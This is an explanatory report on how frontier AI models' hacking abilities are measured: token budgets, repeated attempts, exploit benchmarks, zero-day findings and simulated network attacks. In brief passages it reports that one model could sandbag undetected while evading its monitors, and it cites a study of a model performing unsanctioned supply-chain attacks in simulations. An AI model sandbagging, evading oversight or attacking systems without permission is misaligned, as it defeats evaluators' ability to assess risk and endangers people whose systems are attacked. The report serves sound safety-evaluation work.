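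AISI acknowledges that results under the cap understate what models can do. With the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

The cap understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens, the length of task that leading models could complete reliably rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14, and the past year's trend became about 60% steeper. Applying the same cap to every model keeps test conditions equal but makes progress look slower than it is.

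McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, which shows at which budgets newer models do better. A capped score is still useful for a trend line if readers know about the cap, but it would be poor evidence for a developer's claim that a new model falls below a danger threshold.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

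P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that every attempt fails. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

The same formula shows that a short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all ten attempts, testers can solve (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 to find the highest success rate compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. The answer is about 26%, so the model might still succeed in one attempt out of four.

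| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest true success rate still compatible (95% level) | Chance of at least one success in ten new attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% |

In its recent CTF tests, AISI has averaged results over about five attempts per challenge, at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. Five failures on one challenge are only weak evidence that the model can't solve it. AISI's overall averages are more reliable because they combine results from many challenges.

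The formula works for a single task, but testers can't apply it to an average over many tasks. In the trials by Fan and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 solved 30.4% of the CTF challenges per attempt. If it had had that chance on every challenge, it would have solved more than 99% of them within 16 attempts, but it solved only 39.6%. The model solved some challenges almost every time and never solved most of the others, and repetition helps only with those in between. Across all the models and benchmarks in the study, going from four attempts to 16 added only 1.4 percentage points on average. Changing the scaffold between attempts added much more.

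Testers with a fixed token budget also have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks. Splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line. Newer models gained less from splitting, and a few did worse than with a single long attempt. None of the benchmarks covered cybersecurity, but hacking resembles command-line work more than an exam, so a strong model probably benefits more from long attempts.

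### Fine-tuning and disabled safeguards

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who has a model's files can do it, so it is especially relevant when a developer plans to publish them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions of a model for assessment that refuse fewer requests and may have extra training in the dangerous skill. It argues that refusal training hides abilities that even attackers with few resources could recover through basic fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

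Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared model versions that shared the same starting point and found that their CTF results depended heavily on how they were trained further. Training focused on coding clearly improved some versions and substantially harmed others. A fine-tuned model may do badly because of how it was fine-tuned, so a poor result is weak evidence of a limit on the original model's ability.

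Developers also use classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. Turning them off does not remove the refusals that developers train into the model itself, so testers still need to check the transcripts.

AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for the tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use. The results indicate what the models could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the models. A developer that relies on safeguards to justify a release also needs to test the model with the safeguards on, to see what users can obtain.

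Testers may also turn off safeguards to study a model's inclinations. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt without permission, and the classifiers might have blocked that behaviour. NAAIMES advises evaluators to state whether safeguards were on, explain why, and record any jailbreaks they tried. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or strong safeguards.

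### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can't try every prompt, scaffold and budget, so they have to decide when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. AISI similarly considers how skilled different attackers are at elicitation, how well they know the subject and how much computing they can afford. Testers assessing the risk from unskilled criminals might use only public tools and known jailbreaks, while those worried about a hostile state would also need to try fine-tuning and custom scaffolds.

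This approach does not justify small token budgets. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A petty criminal could afford ten attempts, at around $100 in total. Testers have a better case for limiting custom scaffolds and fine-tuning, since those take skill. But techniques spread quickly after publication, and Fan and colleagues released their self-revising agent along with their results. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to leave a margin for better techniques or treat an assessment as valid only for a limited time.

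Testers can instead try to elicit the most a model can do. This suits a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, which does not specify how skilled or wealthy the user is. It also suits models whose weights are public, because the developer cannot withdraw them. But testers cannot tell when they have reached the model's limit. Each further gain requires twice as many tokens as the one before, and scores may level off because the scaffold is poor, even though the model could do better.

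Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt and a 30% success rate, each success costs about $33. This cost is high when token budgets are small, because few attempts succeed. It falls as budgets grow, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. That is a sensible way to estimate what ordinary criminals could afford, but someone attacking a power grid would probably pay far more than this minimum.

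AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by increasing the budget until a model stops solving harder tasks. This suits a threshold decision better because it measures what the model can do, whether or not the attack is worth the money. It could be expensive, since performance on the CTF challenges had not levelled off at 50 million tokens for any of the ten models. AISI hopes to predict the results of large budgets from smaller runs, but is still developing the methods.

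For a threshold decision, aiming close to the maximum seems the better default. Running 71 challenges five times each at $10 per attempt would cost about $3,550, which is trivial for a large developer. Assessors should also report results at smaller budgets to show what attackers with less money could do.

### No common standard

Testers have not agreed on how to elicit a model's abilities. AISI calls the work "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. NAAIMES has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, so its guide comes close to an international standard. However, most of the demanding cyber evaluations use AI agents, and the guide does not cover tests of agents. It also refers readers elsewhere for advice on scaffolds.

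AISI and Irregular found that some organisations publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, but the practice is not yet consistent. Two tests of the same model may also give different results because of how a provider runs it. Some providers compress a model to save computing power, or reduce the amount of text it can process at once, and NAAIMES warns that this can materially change its abilities. *Feyospace-v1* describes comparisons between laboratories as approximate for similar reasons.

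Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, could defeat most elicitation methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This shows that the model can hide its abilities under such pressure, but not that it does so on its own initiative.

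## Knowledge questions, capture-the-flag challenges and exploit benchmarks

The simplest cyber evaluations are short tests that a computer can run and score without human help. A model that passes a knowledge test knows facts about security. A model that solves a capture-the-flag challenge can solve a puzzle designed to have a solution. A model that passes an exploit benchmark can exploit a flaw in real software, although usually in an old version that the developers have since fixed.

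### Knowledge questions

A typical knowledge question describes a software flaw and asks which of four standard categories it belongs to. The scoring program compares the model's choices with an answer key and reports the share it got right. Guessing alone would earn 25%, so testers can correct for it:

corrected score = (share correct − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly has a corrected score of 80%.

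Knowledge questions cover a wide range of topics in minutes, and a model that scores poorly on them will probably do poorly on harder tests. A high score is much weaker evidence of how a model will do on those tests, because a model can know what a flaw is called without being able to exploit it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes CTIBench, a knowledge benchmark, as a test of threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) and not of exploitation. Attackers can also look up most of the answers, so a high score is poor evidence of uplift over a search engine.

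### Capture-the-flag challenges

In one CTF challenge from 2025, contestants received 19 messages signed with a secret key, along with the source code of the signing program, and had to recover the key. The program hid the key by mixing it with random noise, but the noise was uneven. From the public data, a contestant could calculate 760 readings of each bit of the key, each wrong about 42% of the time. About 319 of the readings would be ones if the bit was 0, and about 441 if it was 1. Chance typically shifts these counts by only about 14, so a contestant who noticed the pattern could work out every bit. Scoring such a challenge is easy because a program only has to check whether the submitted string matches the flag.

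*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved this challenge in 35 minutes. Only 32 of 368 human teams solved it, and they took a median of almost six hours. The researchers, from the non-profit Palisade Research, entered GPT-5 in three live competitions, where it finished 25th of 368 teams, 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518. The organisers had written new challenges for each event, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the solutions. But it solved only ten challenges across the three events, and the researchers sometimes had to show it an error message before it corrected its answer. Newer models have since far surpassed GPT-5.

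AISI maintains its own suite of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They cover web attacks, cryptography, finding and exploiting flaws, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The easier tiers help AISI track weaker models, while the expert tier separates the strongest. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the expert-tier results from spring 2026:

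| Model | Average pass rate, expert tier |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 48.6% |

The top two models lead the others by almost 20 points, which probably reflects a real difference in ability. The 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to rank them.

Older CTF suites are saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the suites no longer distinguish between them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved every challenge in Cybench, a widely used public set, on the first attempt. Saturated suites are still useful for testing weaker models. If a new model fails many Cybench challenges, an assessor can conclude that it is well behind Mythos Preview, provided the testers elicited its abilities properly.

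### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A pass rate depends on which tasks the testers chose, so AISI also calculates a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

One common method is to fit a curve to the results that shows how success falls as tasks get longer:

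P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the length of task the model completes half the time, and *β* describes how steeply the success rate falls as *t* increases. The 80% horizon, which AISI uses most, is *h* × 0.25^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's usual token cap. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

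The faster estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

The tasks were too short to locate the models' time horizons, which requires tasks long enough for a model to start failing. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Under the token cap, GPT-5.5 came close to solving all six, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

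Six tasks are also a small sample. If they are typical of long hacking tasks, a model that can solve only 61% of such tasks would still solve all six about 5% of the time. The 80% horizon could therefore be less than eight hours, and the results set no upper limit on it. AISI would need many more long tasks to narrow the range, but timing experts on tasks that take days is slow and expensive.

Human completion times are also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model with a 16-minute horizon therefore cannot necessarily do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes.

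### From a crash to a working exploit

Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real programs, which can contain millions of lines of code. Most give the agent a copy of the program from before the developers fixed the flaw. The agent may have to find the flaw, write an input that triggers it (a proof of concept) or build an exploit that gives an attacker control. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a proof of concept shows only that a flaw is real, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

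The ability to find flaws can develop separately from the ability to exploit them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Testing only the ability to find flaws would have missed much of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to write a proof of concept, which here is an input that crashes the program. The input passes only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that the agent triggered the right flaw. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

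GPT-5 had the best result in the original study, 22% on a subset of 300 flaws. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 83% on the full set, so CyberGym is also approaching saturation. A related benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 flaws and requires agents to find, trigger and repair each one.

ExploitBench measures how far an agent gets beyond crashing a program. Lee and Brumley used 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The agent receives the developers' fix, which shows where the flaw is, and has up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool use. A scoring program then checks for 16 abilities, grouped into five levels. To confirm that an exploit can read protected memory, for example, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it.

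The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each level in at least one of three runs. It splits the top level in two because a model may divert the program's execution without managing to run its own code.

| What the agent achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
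| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside V8's protective sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Gained access to memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Took control of what the program does next | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by only 37 to 27 in flaws triggered, but by 18 to 0 in flaws exploited to run its own code, which matters most to an attacker. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's scaffold instead of their standard one. According to the research group Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, which made this gap hard to see.

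Even the top level of ExploitBench falls short of a real attack, because the benchmark does not test whether an exploit can evade security software, stay on the machine or work when the attacker does not know the target's exact version. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with others.

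*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software in less detail. It has 898 flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret string from a protected part of the system. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

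With standard defences off and a limit of two hours, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on:

| Model | Successes without defences | Still successful with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
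| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but a smaller share of Mythos Preview's than of the other models'. An assessor concerned with hardened targets should give most weight to the second column of results, because a score without defences would greatly overstate what these models could do to such targets.

The scoring rule also affects the comparison. Mythos Preview retrieved another 69 secret strings, and GPT-5.5 another 90, by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. Wang and colleagues count these as failures so that every model faces the same task, but a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. If these attempts counted as successes, the totals would be almost equal, at 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5.

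Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. A score of 40% could be well below the maximum or close to it.

### A perfect score and a second test

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, less than four months after Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. OpenAI ran its cyber benchmarks without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

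| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, finding flaws in browsers and Linux | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench, reverse engineering | 88.0% | 55.9% |

Astra has saturated ExploitBench, so no later model can score higher. SRE-Bench is close to saturated if testers allow several attempts, since Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four. Models still have room to improve on ExploitGym. OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, but that score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

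OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench because it was worried about contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The original version used publicly known software flaws, and security researchers have published explanations of how to exploit some of them. A model trained on such an explanation may pass without being able to exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

The scoring method gives some protection against memorised answers. The scoring program changes the memory layout between rounds, so an exploit that relies on fixed addresses fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such addresses, and none earned credit for them. A model can still recall a general method and adapt it, as a human expert would. Lee and Brumley think the models drew on remembered techniques, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

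Cheng and colleagues also describe an exploit that memory alone cannot easily explain, since they say no public information about the technique existed. Mythos Preview carried it out by a route that Lee and another expert had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

The rebuilt version contains 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months, which are probably too recent to appear in Astra's training data. Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the two versions differ in other ways. All the original flaws are apparently exploitable, since Astra scored 100% on them, but OpenAI warns that some of the new ones may not be exploitable under the test's conditions. The rebuilt version also includes attacks on official releases of Chrome, whereas the original tests only V8. With just 20 flaws, the margin of error could be as much as 21 percentage points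 either way.

OpenAI says the 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score to 5.5%, and that the model scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra still leads Sol on the new flaws, but by less than the table shows.

A fairer test for contamination compares a model's results on similar tasks from before and after the end of its training data. Wang and colleagues did this for four models on CyberGym and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1's rate dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it had only eight successes among the newer flaws, too few to show whether the drop was real. These results come from 2025 models and may not hold for newer models, which may have been trained on far more material about the same flaws.

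Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models on 12 recent flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All 12 became known after every tested model's training cutoff. Mythos Preview exploited all of them within eight attempts each and took $35 million in simulated funds. Contamination is unlikely to explain this result, but 12 flaws are a small sample, and smart contracts are very different from a company network.

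The flaws from summer 2026 may appear in the training data of models released in 2027, so developers will have to keep replacing the tasks based on them. Each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, unless testers run the old models on the new tasks.

### Current software with no planted flaw

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark gives the agent current software or hardware rather than a known flaw in an old program. The agent must reach a goal that testers can verify, such as running code on a server. Nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a solution. Depending on the challenge, the agent may have to discover a zero-day or exploit a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

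Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels did not predict performance well. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Chance may explain part of this, but the results also suggest that human experts are poor judges of what a model will find difficult. A model that fails easy challenges may therefore still solve harder ones.

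The score of zero on elite challenges is also weak evidence of a limit on capability, because there are only seven of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If those seven are typical, a model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

Irregular also ran 22 shorter tasks. Astra's average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for Sol, but in evasion (avoiding detection) it scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. A single overall score would hide this weakness, which matters for attacks on companies that monitor their networks.

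### Whether a zero-day is better evidence than a score

On FrontierCyber, Astra found a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) in a widely used database system and built an exploit that ran code on the server. It also found and used two zero-days during the rebuilt version of ExploitBench.

There is a good case that a model's discovery of a new zero-day is stronger evidence of dangerous capability than any benchmark score. If nobody had published the vulnerability, it cannot have been in the training data, and no puzzle designer had ensured that there was one to find. The discovery also shows that the model can do something with real consequences, whereas inferring real-world capability from a score requires several further assumptions.

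The main objection is that zero-days differ enormously in value. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched 431 open-source projects in the CyberGym study, GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, although GPT-4.1 had reproduced less than 10% of the flaws in the benchmark. Most developers would not have considered either model capable of a major attack. The researchers confirmed that the zero-days were real but did not show that an attacker could use them to take control of a system.

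If a model that poses little danger would almost certainly find some zero-day in a search of 431 projects, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the discovery hardly changes the odds that a model is dangerous. One discovery in ten attempts shows much more ability than one in ten thousand, yet announcements of new zero-days often leave out the number of attempts.

Even flaws in important products can be of limited use. Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile phone that let an app change or delete text messages without permission. The app first needed permission to read the messages, so the flaw alone would not give an outsider access to the phone. Bounties are a rough measure of a flaw's value. The test runs for *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) found three new flaws and earned $20,000 from Google. But a bounty reflects what a company will pay for a report, which may differ greatly from the flaw's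 value to an attacker or the damage it could cause.

How well the target is defended matters just as much. On FrontierCyber, Astra also exploited a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

Astra has also succeeded with such defences in place. In tests led by security experts, OpenAI found that Astra could take over a hardened browser by combining new flaws. The attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. OpenAI also reports that Astra found several new flaws in a hardened operating system and within 12 hours used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account. These results are much stronger evidence than the phone flaw, because a model without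 advanced skills would be very unlikely to achieve them.

They seem to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Differences in the targets, the time allowed or experts' help in setting up the tests may explain this. OpenAI has withheld the product names and detailed configurations to protect users who have not yet installed a fix. This is sensible, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI and Irregular mean the same thing by "hardened".

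The claim therefore holds only for some zero-days. A working exploit against a well-defended target with its normal protections on is stronger evidence of dangerous ability than a high score on old flaws, but a new crash in a little-used program is weaker evidence than a good ExploitGym result with defences on. Failing to find a zero-day is weak evidence of safety, because the software may contain no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed.

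Zero-days are also poor for tracking progress. Once developers have fixed a flaw, later models cannot find it in the current version, and their training data may describe it. FrontierCyber partly solves this problem by giving different models the same versions of many products and counting how many goals each achieves. Testers can then compare success rates while keeping the realism of new flaws.

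## Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one program or one machine. A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out the rest of the attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's ranges as expert-built simulated networks in which computers, services and flaws form a chain from first access to a final goal. NIST uses the same definition.

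The model works alone towards a goal, such as copying a protected database, and has to decide which machines to examine and in what order.

A CTF challenge tests one skill in a small system. In a cyber range, the model also has to plan, because a password found on one machine may be useful only ten steps later, on another machine. It has to detect when a step has failed, work out why and try another route. A model that can carry out every technique in the chain can still fail if it loses track of what it has found or uses up its token budget on an approach that doesn't work.

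### Why short tests predict long attacks poorly

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's best-known range does, and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent and the model cannot repair any error, its chance of completing the whole attack is:

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

A model with 99% reliability per step would complete the attack 72% of the time. On a hundred short tasks, these two models would differ by about four successes, which could easily be due to chance.

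The ability to recover from failed steps matters just as much. If the first model detects each failure and retries the step once with the same chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and it completes the attack 92% of the time.

| Reliability per step | All 32 steps, no repair | All 32 steps, one more try at each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
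| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A model that has a 90% chance of getting a step right, and can retry each failed step once with the same chance, does as well as a model that gets 99% of steps right without retrying. Short tasks give a model few chances to recover from an error it made hours earlier. Some errors allow no second try, such as crashing the only server that leads further into the network.

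Irregular tested two OpenAI models on short and long tasks. Its CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% | 6 points |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 points |

The long scenarios seem to require something that the short tasks do not test. A chain of 21 steps with 94% reliability per step would succeed about 27% of the time, which matches Sol's score, but the same calculation predicts a perfect score for Astra, which failed about two attempts in five. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so its failures were probably due more often to inconsistency than to a missing skill.

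The simple formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard, whereas models tend to get stuck at particular points. On the 32-step range, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that testers cannot tell from the record of a run whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. They could distinguish these explanations by starting the model just after the step that stopped it.

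### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The 32-step range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. McFadyen and colleagues describe the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the data, the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can measure partial progress.

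AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first complete solutions of the range. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The three full solutions account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 of the range's 32 steps. A human attacker could therefore have taken over from a typical failed attempt more than halfway through.

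AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. AISI concluded that a developer can noticeably change a model's capability without releasing a new model. But the two results on this range are not enough to show that the newer version was better. If both versions had the same success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The newer version would have needed 9 successes in 10 attempts to meet the usual 5% standard.

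The uncertainty around each result is just as wide. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, while AISI later reported 3 in 10, so a single run should count for little. Neither figure is enough to rank GPT-5.5 confidently against either version of Mythos Preview.

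Other evidence does suggest the newer version was stronger. According to Epoch AI, the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the newer one was much better at developing exploits. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. The model first has to get through ordinary office systems. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck there, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment, as AISI acknowledged. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

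Both ranges are easier to attack than most real networks in important ways. The model starts with access to the network. The ranges have no security tools or defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

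### Ranges with ordinary defences

AISI then built ranges with stronger protection. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares the two models on three of them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3.1 Pro and published its weights in November 2026, so anyone can download and run it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

In the first range, Doing Life, the model starts inside a small company network and has to complete a 23-step attack. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the network blocks weaker ways of logging in and requires computers to sign their messages cryptographically. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside without any passwords and can reach only a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind it have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. The third range, Zero Energy, has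 no planted route at all. The results come from Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; reached step 20 of 23 on average | Solved in 2 of 10 attempts; reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Solved in 1 of 10 attempts | Not solved; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
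| Zero Energy | Not solved in 12 attempts | Not solved in 12 attempts |

Antivirus software and sensible settings did not reliably stop either model once it was inside the network. Starting outside the network made the task harder, but Doing Life Advanced also has stronger defences, so the results do not show how much of the added difficulty came from the starting point.

The finding that the models are comparable does not show that they are equal. The results on Doing Life are compatible with Kimi's true success rate being about 26 percentage points below Mythos 5's, or 44 points above it. Faisal reports that AISI could not rule out modest differences. The average number of steps is better evidence that the models are close, because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

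AISI also tested the two models under slightly different conditions. It switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as Moonshot had released it. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the limit on The Last Ones. Kimi appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which fits AISI's July estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months.

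### A public range with traps

AISI keeps its ranges private, which makes solutions less likely to leak into training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai published a set of ranges that anyone can use.

The benchmark covers two stages of an attack. In the first, the agent has to find and exploit 110 flaws in 15 real web applications from outside. In the second, the agent is given a way into one of eight simulated company networks and tested on how far it can spread. The networks contain 156 internal computers in total, including some without any known flaw, so the agent has to work out which ones are worth attacking. Some networks also have security software and honeypots, decoy machines meant to catch intruders.

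Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, each a model with its scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex scaffold, had the best results:

| Stage | Minimal information | More concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through a network | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The hints help show where the agent fails. For web applications, the hints can include which pages are vulnerable and the type of flaw. They doubled the success rate, so finding the flaw was a large part of the difficulty. For internal networks, the agent failed more than half the tasks even with the fullest hints, which include a map and the specific known flaws, so much of the difficulty there was in carrying out the attack.

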